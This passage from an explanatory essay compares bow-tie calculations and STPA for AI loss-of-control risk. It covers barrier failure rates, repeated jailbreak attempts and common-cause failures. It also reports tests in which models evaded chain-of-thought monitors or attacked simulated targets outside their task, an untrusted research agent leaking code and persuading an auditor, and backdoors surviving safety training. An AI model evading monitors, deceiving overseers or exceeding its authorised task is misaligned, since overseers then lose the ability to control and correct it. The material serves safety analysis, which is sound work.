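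This concerns only the researchers' uncertainty about the failure rates. Separately, the barriers themselves may fail together, which could change both the central estimate and the interval.

The severity score has a different fault. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 "conditional on the top event", and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios. But by its own formula, the score already includes the probability of the top event. It is low largely because the model puts the chance of losing control at about one in eight. To see how bad things would be once control was lost, the analyst has to leave that probability out:

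| Consequence | Severity | Chance that its barriers all fail | Contribution after loss of control (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 8 | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% | 1.9 |
| Shortages of resources | 8 | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39.0% | 3.5 |
| Human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 22.8% | 2.3 |
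| Cascading global failures | 10 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| Total | | | 14.1 |

The total is about 14.1 on a scale that ends at 10, because the formula adds the scores of consequences that can occur together. The total is therefore not a point on the original scale. Multiplying it by 12.8% gives 1.8, close to the published score.

The barriers on the right reduce the total by 73%, from the 52 it would be if they all failed. But this reduction follows from the preprint's assumed failure rates, and assuming that the barriers usually work would have made it larger. The score is therefore not evidence that mitigation would work after people had lost control.

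The probability of each consequence is easier to interpret. The recalculated inputs imply an almost 3% chance that people are marginalized, disempowered or extinct by 2070, though this figure has all the weaknesses of the model.

### What such a model is still good for

The preprint's most useful feature is its table of inputs, which lets other people redo the calculation. A reader who thinks that kill switches would almost always fail can raise their failure rate from 60% to 95%, which lifts the total risk from 12.4% to 13.7%. Two people who disagree only about kill switches therefore do not disagree much about the overall risk in this model. If one of them also thinks that deceptive alignment has a 60% chance of arising instead of 20%, the total rises by another 5.4 percentage points, so they have reason to discuss deceptive alignment first.

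The same method can rank controls, but the ranking depends on how the analyst groups them. The preprint's sensitivity test left out limits on compute. Varying these limits from the low end to the high end of their range changes the result by about 11.5%, slightly more than the 10.5% for alignment techniques, which ranked first among the barriers tested. The finding that the threats matter most has a similar weakness, because the test varied all six threats together but only some of the barriers. Varying all 17 barrier entries together gives a range from 6.6% to 20.8%, wider than the range for the threats. Before using such a ranking to set a budget, a company should therefore compare each control with every other and check that the order holds under reasonable changes to the inputs.

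Even a very inaccurate estimate can show whether a risk exceeds a limit if the gap between them is wide enough. The preprint compares its result with a risk of one in a million, which some US and Canadian departments treat as negligible. It cites guides to assessing contaminated land for that figure, so it may be the wrong limit for a global catastrophe. But even the lowest result, 4.3%, is more than 40,000 times higher. Anyone who accepts the model's structure, and accepts the low ends of its ranges as true minimums, must conclude that the risk exceeds that limit. A sceptic would have to reject some of those minimums, and could say which. If the limit were 10%, the model could not show whether the risk was above or below it.

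For uses like these, a range of probabilities reflects the uncertainty better than a median given to a decimal place. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal to sort risks into bands that span orders of magnitude, which would suit the evidence better. With correlated errors in its inputs, the preprint's model supports a statement such as "between about one in twenty and one in four, if these inputs are roughly right".

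## The case that chains of events miss important hazards

Better inputs would not make a calculation accurate if the diagram left out the way the accident happens. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks that the standard diagrams often leave it out. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) points out that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. She says that some of them, including the fault tree, the bow tie and standard probabilistic risk assessment, are based on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are now incomplete.

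One of those assumptions is that an accident requires something to fail. In a system that depends on software, the parts can together cause an accident even when each one works as its designers intended.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In a passage quoted in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), she attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour". A *controller*, which can be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses actions using a *process model*, its picture of how the process works and what state it is in. If that picture is wrong, the controller can follow its rules and still choose a dangerous action.

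Koessler and Schuett use an example from aircraft wheel brakes. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero, which can mislead two controllers at once. The sensor may be accurate, since a skidding wheel can stop turning while the aircraft is still moving. In that case, a more reliable sensor would not prevent the error.

The formula for minimal cut sets makes the objection precise. If every part works, the set of failures S is empty and π(S) = 0, so the fault tree predicts no top event. A bow tie also predicts no top event if every barrier works.

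Before an accident, a team usually looks for failures by asking how each barrier could break and by testing it against its specification. In the accidents that concern Leveson, neither check reveals a problem. A defender of the bow tie could answer that a barrier that did not stop the threat has failed, whatever its specification says. That is a fair description after an accident, but it does not help the team find the problem beforehand.

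### The four steps of STPA

Leveson has developed STPA since 2004 to search for accidents of this kind. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The team lists the *losses* it wants to prevent, such as deaths, and the *system-level hazards* that could lead to them, such as an aircraft leaving its runway. Inverting each system-level hazard gives a constraint: the aircraft must stay on the runway.
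2. The team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what, through which actions, and what feedback each controller receives. Managers and engineers can appear in it alongside machines.
3. The team looks for *unsafe control actions*. For each action, it asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
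4. The team writes *loss scenarios* that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a correct action might not take effect.

In STPA, a system-level hazard is an unsafe state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This is closer to a bow tie's top event than to its hazard.

### A release decision in which every team does its job

Suppose that an AI company is about to release a model that knows some biology. In this invented case, four groups share the work:

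- The evaluation team tests whether the model can help somebody modify a virus. The result is accurate, and it falls below the company's danger threshold.
- The safeguards team installs the lighter of two answer filters, as company policy prescribes for a model below the threshold.
- The product team then connects the model to a search tool. Policy requires new tests after retraining, but nobody has retrained the model.
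- The release committee checks that every required report is present and favourable, and approves the release.

The search tool puts the model above the threshold. The model then reaches the public with a filter designed for a weaker system, even though no test was wrong, no equipment broke and nobody disobeyed a rule.

In an STPA of this case, the loss is an epidemic. The system-level hazard is that the public can use a system whose dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards were built for. The committee is a controller that can order tests, and approve, delay or withdraw a release. It gets its feedback from the evaluation and safeguards reports. The analysts' diagram of the groups has no arrow from the product team to the evaluators or the committee.

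They then go through the committee's actions:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The committee orders no new tests after the product team adds a tool |
| Taken in the wrong circumstances | The committee approves a product that differs from the one the evaluators tested |
| Taken at the wrong time | The committee withdraws the product weeks after learning of the difference |
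| Kept up for the wrong time | The committee lets an old approval cover later updates |

In one loss scenario for the second row, every report uses the same model name, so the committee believes the tested model and the product are identical. The company could require each approval to specify an exact configuration, including the tools, and set its release software to run only that configuration.

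In a bow tie of the same case, the top event would be that someone who intends mass harm obtains usable help. The line from a hostile user would cross the release gate, the model's trained refusals and the filter. An auditor would find the gate and the filter working as intended, since the tests are accurate and the filter blocks what its designers meant it to block. The same outdated test result both opened the gate and weakened the filter, but the diagram has no arrow from that result to the filter. The product team would probably not appear, because it is neither a threat nor a barrier.

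A bow tie can record this problem once someone has thought of it. A careful team could add "the product changes after testing" as a degradation factor on the release gate, and the software check as a new barrier. STPA makes analysts more likely to notice the problem in the first place, because they must include everyone who can change the product in their diagram and ask when a correctly issued approval could be dangerous.

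### An STPA of an untrusted research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read sensitive code, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. A weaker model, a second copy of the agent and a human auditor check its work. Developers on a "blue team" maintain these controls and can shut the agent down.

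Mylius took this set-up from a sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. He listed six possible losses and 18 system-level hazards. To show how the method works, he followed one loss, that of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard that could cause it, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

In one of the unsafe control actions he found, the blue team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown. In the corresponding loss scenario, the company wants to finish high-priority research. The blue team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leadership, and the decision-makers underestimate the damage a leak would do. The agent keeps running and the code leaks. His other worked scenarios involve a software bug, an auditor whom the agent persuades, and a gap in monitoring.

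In a bow tie, the shutdown would be a barrier and commercial pressure would be a degradation factor. The loss scenario is more useful to the company because it separates a mistaken belief from a lack of authority, which need different remedies. Training might correct the belief, but security staff who already want to shut the agent down need the authority to do it.

According to Mylius, STPA made explicit several factors that the safety case would need to address. It is hard to say how much the earlier analysis had missed, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and he does not count what it lacked. He also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same factors. His comparison with the companies' own practice is more informative. Their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no structured way to identify hazards, which makes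 it difficult for anyone to check what the companies have overlooked.

### A checklist for loss of control

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the same theory to build a checklist that other analysts can use in the fourth step. (STPA is based on STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents.) They studied the simplest arrangement, in which people control a running system that contains an AI, and worked through each part of the control loop.

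| Part of the loop | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The controllers' rules | After a period without accidents, they relax a safeguard that they now think was unnecessary |
| The controllers' process model | They think the AI is less capable than it is, so their safeguards suit a weaker system |
| The system containing the AI | The AI obeys a command only when the command does not conflict with its own goals |
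| Feedback | The AI gives the controllers misleading information |
| The means of acting | An update takes so long to test and approve that it arrives too late |

An example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, the agent discovers patterns that predict a plot better than the terms the controllers chose, and starts to rely on those patterns. The controllers notice that it is ignoring messages with the chosen terms and order it to flag them. This correction makes the agency more likely to miss a plot.

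A bow tie would show the human check as a barrier. Here the barrier works as intended, in that people detect a deviation, decide to correct it and act, but the correction increases the danger. Letting agents disobey would be a poor remedy, because the controllers could not easily tell this agent from one that ignored the terms for a bad reason. The controllers need feedback on why the agent left a message unflagged and whether its new patterns predict plots.

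Barrett and colleagues also stress that safety can decline slowly. Staff grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, or keep relying on an outdated understanding of the system. Several weaknesses can build up before an event exposes them all. Following Leveson, they warn investigators against addressing only that event, and recommend regular audits and a formal review of every change. Such a review could have caught the new search tool in the release case.

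They did not compare their framework with any other method, so the study does not show that a bow tie would have missed these scenarios. It also left out self-improving AI, groups of AI agents, malicious people, and the managers and regulators above the controllers, all of which could matter in a catastrophe. They leave open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a system, trying to draw one might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

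### Control that erodes at several levels

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* applies STPA to organisations as well as machines. An essay named after the book extends the control structure for AI upward from the agent and its monitors to company leadership, regulators, courts and the public. Its writer worked on models of loss of control at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The essay describes loss of control as a process that often begins with a breach at one of these levels and then escalates, as each step weakens the controls against the next. Most machines cannot interfere with the institutions that oversee them, but an AI system might. It could tamper with the logs its operators read, or help somebody lobby against a regulation. If AI takes over more of a company's research, the company will have fewer employees who might object to a decision or report it.

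The process may have no single moment at which people lose control, and so no clear top event for a bow tie. An analyst can still draw a useful bow tie for one step, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. But separate diagrams for every step would leave out the links between steps unless somebody added them, and those links make the process dangerous. The essay offers its account as a way of thinking about the problem and does not test it against real cases.

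### Counts of what each method finds

If Leveson is right, STPA should find problems that older methods miss. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with the fault tree and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component can fail and what would follow. The experiment did not test the bow tie, but a bow tie's left half is a simplified fault tree.

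Twenty-one students worked in three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each system. They had up to two hours per analysis to write safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
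| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the most time, about a third longer than the fault tree, but produced nearly twice as many requirements. It therefore took less time per requirement. The STPA groups used almost the whole two hours, so a longer session might have widened the gap.

The figures have several weaknesses. The three shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no requirement appeared on two lists or the total counted duplicates. If it did, the column shows how long each list was, not how much of the real danger each method found. The list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Each method's score rests on only three group reports, and nobody weighted the requirements by importance. The students also had little experience in safety analysis, and their task was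 to find software requirements, which is what STPA is designed for.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. But Leveson had invented the method she and her colleagues were judging. Koessler and Schuett report that STPA's advantage over established techniques is still contested, and that using it may reveal different causes rather than more of them. If so, a company would need to use STPA alongside the established techniques.

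Ordinary STPA may also miss hazards in systems that learn. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared it with an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers the development process and the detailed functions of machine learning. STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. The same paper introduced DeepSTPA, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

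### Long lists and few priorities

The main practical objection to STPA is the effort it takes. Koessler and Schuett gave it their lowest rating, "encouraged", because it takes a long time to learn and to apply. Mylius numbers his control actions up to at least 24, and asking four questions about each gives at least 96 questions. Most of the actions can be unsafe in several ways, each with several possible causes, so the resulting list is long.

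Mylius replies that a company can start small. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in the reliability of a service. According to Google's account, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This shows that a small team can get useful results, but the claim about preventing incidents relies on hindsight.

Mylius also suggests that a company rank its work by the losses it most wants to prevent, since STPA records which system-level hazards each unsafe action could cause. This would hardly narrow the list in his own example, where three of the four actions he examined in detail lead to the same 12 hazards and the fourth leads to ten. STPA also does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Mylius defends the lack of numbers by arguing that AI has too little history to supply them, but a company with a limited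 budget would still need to judge likelihood to choose what to work on.

Language models could do some of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small tasks that people can check. A company that automates its safety analysis this way also has to analyse the tool it uses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and found hazards that included a model call that nobody logged, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that influenced the analysis.

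### Putting the results into a bow tie

The two methods can also work together. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* used STPA to find risk scenarios for teams of robots, then evaluated and classified the scenarios with a bow tie. The bow tie helps organize STPA's long list of scenarios and gives managers a diagram they can read quickly.

For the AI release, the analyst could put the outdated approval on a side branch of the release gate and draw the configuration check as a new barrier. The bow tie would then show where the check acts, and the control structure would remain a separate record of why the company needs it.

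Starting with a bow tie, as Koessler and Schuett advise, saves effort, but the company would then have to use a diagram that leaves out most interactions to judge which issues need STPA. The release decision looks simple in a bow tie, so the company might not examine it more closely. It would be safer to draw at least a rough control structure first for any decision that passes through several teams.

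Feedback is harder to fit into a bow tie, but linked models can represent some of it. A modeller can draw a bow tie for each quarter and let the results of one quarter change the failure rates in the next. In the earlier invented example, the filter fails in 5% of attempts and misuse through accounts causes 0.125 top events a year. Suppose that after every quarter without a known incident, managers relax the filter and its failure rate rises by a fifth. After eight such quarters, the filter fails in 21.5% of attempts and this misuse causes about 0.54 top events a year. A single bow tie with the original figures would still give 0.125.

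Whoever builds the linked model must already know that quiet quarters lead managers to relax the filter, and must estimate how quickly they do it. Drawing the control structure can reveal this tendency, because it shows that managers set the filter's strictness partly from reports of past incidents. Estimating the speed requires data on how managers have behaved.

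## Whether AI barriers have stable failure rates and fail independently

A bow tie calculation multiplies the failure rates of the barriers on each line. The result is accurate only if each rate stays the same long enough to measure and use, and if the failure of one barrier does not make the next more likely to fail. Engineers can often justify these assumptions for valves and sensors, and they have standard corrections for failures with a shared cause. The assumptions are harder to justify for AI barriers, because attackers keep trying to get past them and companies keep replacing the models around them.

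### Where a valve's failure rate comes from

A safety valve can break without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it until an emergency. In HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, an illustration from Britain's workplace safety regulator, a valve breaks 0.016 times a year and the plant shuts down to test it every four years. Just after a test, the valve works. The chance that it has broken then grows by about 1.6 percentage points a year, to about 6.4% just before the next test. The average over the four years is half of that:

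Probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032

Lundteigen and Rausand derive this formula and set out its assumptions in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The formula assumes that valves fail at a constant rate, so one that has lasted three years is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. It also assumes that each test leaves the valve as good as new. HSE adds that emergencies must occur no more than about once a year. According to iTeh's summary, *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a draft international report on machine safety leaves users to verify that a constant rate suits their own system.

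Engineers can estimate these rates because plants contain many copies of the same part. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component fails twice in a million hours and would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. Testing a single component would reveal very little about the failure rate, but a plant with 25 of them would find a failure about every two years. Running thousands of copies of an AI model does not help in the same way, because the copies are identical and share any unknown weakness.

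An incomplete test also limits how low the probability of failure on demand can go, however often the test is run. In HSE's example, a quick check every three months that would catch just over half of the valve's failures lowers this probability from 0.032 to 0.015. Checking every hour would lower it only to 0.014, because the other failures still go unnoticed until the shutdown. Similarly, a company that runs the same known attacks against its filter every week will soon notice if one of them starts to work, but it learns nothing about attacks that its testers have not thought of.

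Some AI barriers can fail the way a valve does. A server crash, for example, can take a filter offline, and the company can estimate how often this happens. But suppose the filter is offline for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. An accident at a random moment has a 1% chance of happening while the filter is offline, but a person who tries to get past it every hour will almost certainly find it offline at some point.

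### Attackers who try again

Software does not wear out, so analysts can describe its reliability differently. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* considers a model in which safety software has the same chance of failing each time the system calls on it, however many times this has happened before. If that chance is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

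P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A barrier that fails on 1% of attempts has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100, and a 95% chance in 300. To keep the chance at 1% over 300 attempts, the barrier would have to fail only about once in 30,000 attempts.

The number of attempts in a test limits how low a failure rate the test can support. If a filter's true failure rate were 1%, a team would have only a 5% chance of making 300 independent attempts without getting past it. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 30,000, it would need about 90,000 attempts without a success.

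Real attempts are not independent, so the failure rate per attempt is not enough to work out how many people will get through. The invented cases below all have an average failure rate of 1% per attempt.

| Where the 1% comes from | Attackers who get through within 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| One attacker in 100 has a method that always works, and the others never succeed | 1% |
| Half of the attackers succeed in 2% of attempts, and the others never succeed | 50% |
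| Every attempt by every attacker has a 1% chance | 95% |

A company that says its filter stops 99% of attacks could be in any of these situations. Attackers may also learn from each refusal, making their later attempts more likely to work. If someone publishes a working method, others can copy it until the provider repairs the filter. The failure rate then jumps after publication and falls after the repair, whereas the valve formula uses a steady rate.

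If the provider suspends an account after ten attempts, the chance of success in the independent case falls from 95% to 9.6%. But someone who can open 30 accounts has 300 attempts again.

### What tests have found about AI safeguards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the 2026 review that found little evidence on how well controls work, gives several reasons to doubt that a safeguard has a single failure rate. Language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, so the rate depends on the user's language. Suppressing dangerous knowledge in a trained model works in most situations, but determined users can recover the knowledge. Monitoring may also become outdated as models and their users change.

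The review also cites a public competition in which people made over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, so the weakness is not limited to one developer. The review does not report the number of attempts, so the count does not give a failure rate. Any rate from the competition would also describe volunteers, who may be more or less persistent than someone planning mass harm.

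Reasoning monitors are one barrier that can weaken when a company replaces its model. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor reads these steps for signs of misbehaviour, so it works only if they reveal what the model is doing. OpenAI calls this property *monitorability*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition, which is how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

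In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The evidence had looked encouraging in March. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described tests in which researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time in long chains of thought.

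Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives results for three generations of models. The middle column comes from OpenAI's tests of shorter chains of thought, so its figures are not comparable with the 0.3%. The last column comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested whether models would attack targets outside their authorised task. All the attacks were simulated.

| Model | Changed its reasoning as instructed | Completed an attack outside its task |
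|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 0% (in fewer runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 29.2% |

The 60.9% measures leaving out a word on request, which is different from concealing a plan, so it is not a monitor's failure rate. In some of the tests that Inc. Russia describes, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors, but mostly in tests that told them to try. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These results do not provide a number for a bow tie, but they suggest that a company would be too optimistic if it measured its monitor's failure rate on GPT-5.6 Sol and kept using that rate for Astra.

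The attack figures also depend on the instructions. When the institute told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds, the model completed far fewer attacks. An analyst estimating a failure rate for "the agent respects its limits" would have to specify how the operators worded those limits.

Other barriers changed in different directions. According to Financial Express, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this resistance then declined in the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and that OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors, so one change of model can weaken two barriers at once.

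### How shared causes defeat redundancy

Engineers call the failure of several barriers for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. Two pumps may lose power together, or a technician may make the same mistake on both. The *beta-factor model*, which Lundteigen and Rausand use, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the similar components at once. The remaining failures occur independently. If two barriers each fail with a small probability *p*, then approximately:

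P(both fail) = [(1 − β) × p]² + β × p

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the fuller formula from an international standard for electronic safety systems. The formula has separate fractions for failures that the equipment detects and failures that stay hidden.

Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the formula gives 0.0081% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times as high. The difference grows as the barriers improve:

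| Each barrier fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 times |

If each barrier becomes a tenth as likely to fail, independent double failures become 100 times less likely, but shared failures become only 10 times less likely. Shared failures therefore soon account for most of the remaining failures. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs at least two of its three sensors to work. A tenth of each sensor's failures are shared, and these account for about 87% of the system's probability of failure.

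Barriers can also fail together because they weaken at the same time. If a plant tests two valves on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. In Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, this makes a double failure a third more likely than the product of the valves' average failure probabilities, even with no shared cause. An AI company that updates two filters on the same day could have the same problem, since both would become outdated as attackers found new methods.

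AI barriers can fail together for many reasons. A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the provider's filter, account suspensions and monitoring. If the same model powers an agent and the program that checks its work, both may miss the same error. Retraining can also undo earlier safety work. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many other areas.

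### The June 2026 model with dependent barriers

The June 2026 model of loss of control assumes that its barriers fail independently, so it multiplies the failure rates on each path. Its most likely values give a 12.4% chance of losing control by 2070. If the barriers on each path instead failed together as often as their failure rates allow, the chance of all of them failing would equal the lowest rate on the path, because they cannot all fail more often than the most reliable one does. The results in the table below use that lowest rate in place of the product.

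| Threat | Probability before barriers | Lowest failure rate on the path | Contribution if independent | Contribution if failing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | 15% | 40% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Seeking power and resources | 18% | 40% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 45% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Locked-in values | 12% | 45% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 40% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
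| Malicious misuse | 10% | 45% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The total rises to about 38%, three times the original figure, without any change to the failure rates. Combining the six paths with the formula for an OR gate, instead of adding them, gives about 32%.

Barriers could fail together this way if the AI's general ability determined whether each one held. An AI that could defeat the strongest barrier on a path could then defeat the weaker ones too. According to the notes to the June 2026 model, containment becomes less effective as AI becomes more capable, which supports part of this idea. But an AI might be good at persuading its guards and bad at getting round a hardware limit, so 38% is an upper limit rather than a best estimate. If the barriers had a 10% chance of being fully dependent and were otherwise independent, the total would be 15%, and with a 50% chance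 it would be 25%.

In theory, the total could also be zero. On the line for misuse, access control fails 45% of the time and international governance 55%, so the two might never fail on the same occasion. On each of the other lines, too, at least one barrier could work every time. This is unlikely, but because it is possible, the same threats and failure rates are consistent with any total from 0% to 38%, and only an assumption about how the barriers' failures depend on each other can narrow that range.

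The ranking of the threats also changes. Misuse has only two barriers, which makes it the second-largest contributor to the risk when barriers fail independently. When they fail together, it becomes the smallest, because the third barriers on the other lines no longer help. Full dependence also changes which barrier to improve, because a small improvement reduces the risk only if it is made to the most reliable barrier on a line.

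If the barriers on the right side also fail together, the chance that people are marginalized, disempowered or extinct by 2070 rises from almost 3% to about 19%.

This model's weak barriers limit the increase from dependence to a factor of three. In the earlier invented misuse example, the filter failed in 5% of attempts and the other two barriers on its line failed in 10% and 50%. If the barriers on each line in that example failed together, the total would rise about nineteenfold, from 0.133 to 2.54 top events a year.

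### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

AI companies often describe their approach to safety as *defence in depth*, which means using several protections in case some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on the protections failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

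Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The conditions include an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals, AI systems that collude, sudden jumps in ability, and a technique so expensive that companies avoid it. Five of the techniques appear below.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
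|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 of 7 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 of 7 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 of 7 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges them | 5 of 7, with one unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 of 7 |

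Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses. The same six conditions threaten both AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, and five of them also threaten human feedback. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only one condition clearly threatens both: a model may behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai suggest combining them, but know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose system.

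They call their analysis exploratory, and it is limited as evidence about barriers. They judged each technique by argument instead of testing it, and did not estimate how often any of the conditions would occur. They also focused on conditions likely to affect many techniques rather than weaknesses specific to one, which makes overlap more likely to appear. The analysis leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which make up many of the barriers in a bow tie, so it cannot show whether a filter and a monitor tend to fail together.

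Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment that provides more direct evidence. Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave, then tried to remove this behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. The behaviour could survive all three. The researchers created the problem deliberately, so the result shows that the techniques can fail together, but not that they often do. Until better tests exist, a company that uses several similar kinds of safety training should draw them as one barrier.

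### Modelling dependence and using unlike barriers

Defenders of calculation can reply that dependence is a reason to improve the method rather than abandon it. Touzet and colleagues accept that published AI risk estimates tend to overlook dependence, and they recommend methods that include it, such as the Bayesian network and the *copula*. A copula is a function that keeps each barrier's own failure rate but adds a separate setting for how strongly the barriers fail together. The analyst can change this setting and see how much the overall risk estimate changes.

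These methods still need evidence about joint failures, some of which a company could collect by testing its barriers against the same attacks. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of the failures are shared, 10,000 independent attacks should produce about 11 double failures, compared with about one if the barriers are independent. A test this large is feasible with automated attacks. It would not measure dependence under attacks the testers left out, or in the next version of the model.

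A company can also reduce dependence by choosing barriers that work in different ways. Suppose it has a filter that fails 1% of the time. If it adds a similar filter that is equally reliable and shares a tenth of the first one's failures, both would fail together 0.11% of the time. A different kind of check that fails 5% of the time but is fully independent would reduce this to 0.05%, so the less reliable barrier is the better choice here. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that fail less often.

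Some AI barriers differ in ways that help them fail independently. A filter checks the words in a conversation, while a DNA supplier checks an order, so new phrasing that gets past the filter does not help with the supplier. Removing dangerous material from the training data could also help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports early evidence that this can leave a model without knowledge of a complex scientific field, although it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, according to Financial Express. These might still work when the model's written reasoning reveals little, but a single new model could weaken both these monitors and those that read the written reasoning.

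Barriers that differ from one another can be expensive. The three techniques that share most of their weaknesses in Dung and Mai's analysis are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. Two techniques that Dung and Mai consider promising would require very different training, and would probably produce less capable systems or cost much more. Cost also affects reasoning monitors. Inc. Russia reports that a small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so companies have a financial reason to choose the one that is harder to monitor.

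To deal with unstable failure rates, a company could give each rate an expiry date and record the model version, the attacks and the number of attempts used to measure it. It would then repeat the test before each release and whenever someone published a new method of attack. The European Union's Code of Practice requires a safety margin that allows for people getting round safeguards or switching them off. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, AI companies often leave such margins out.

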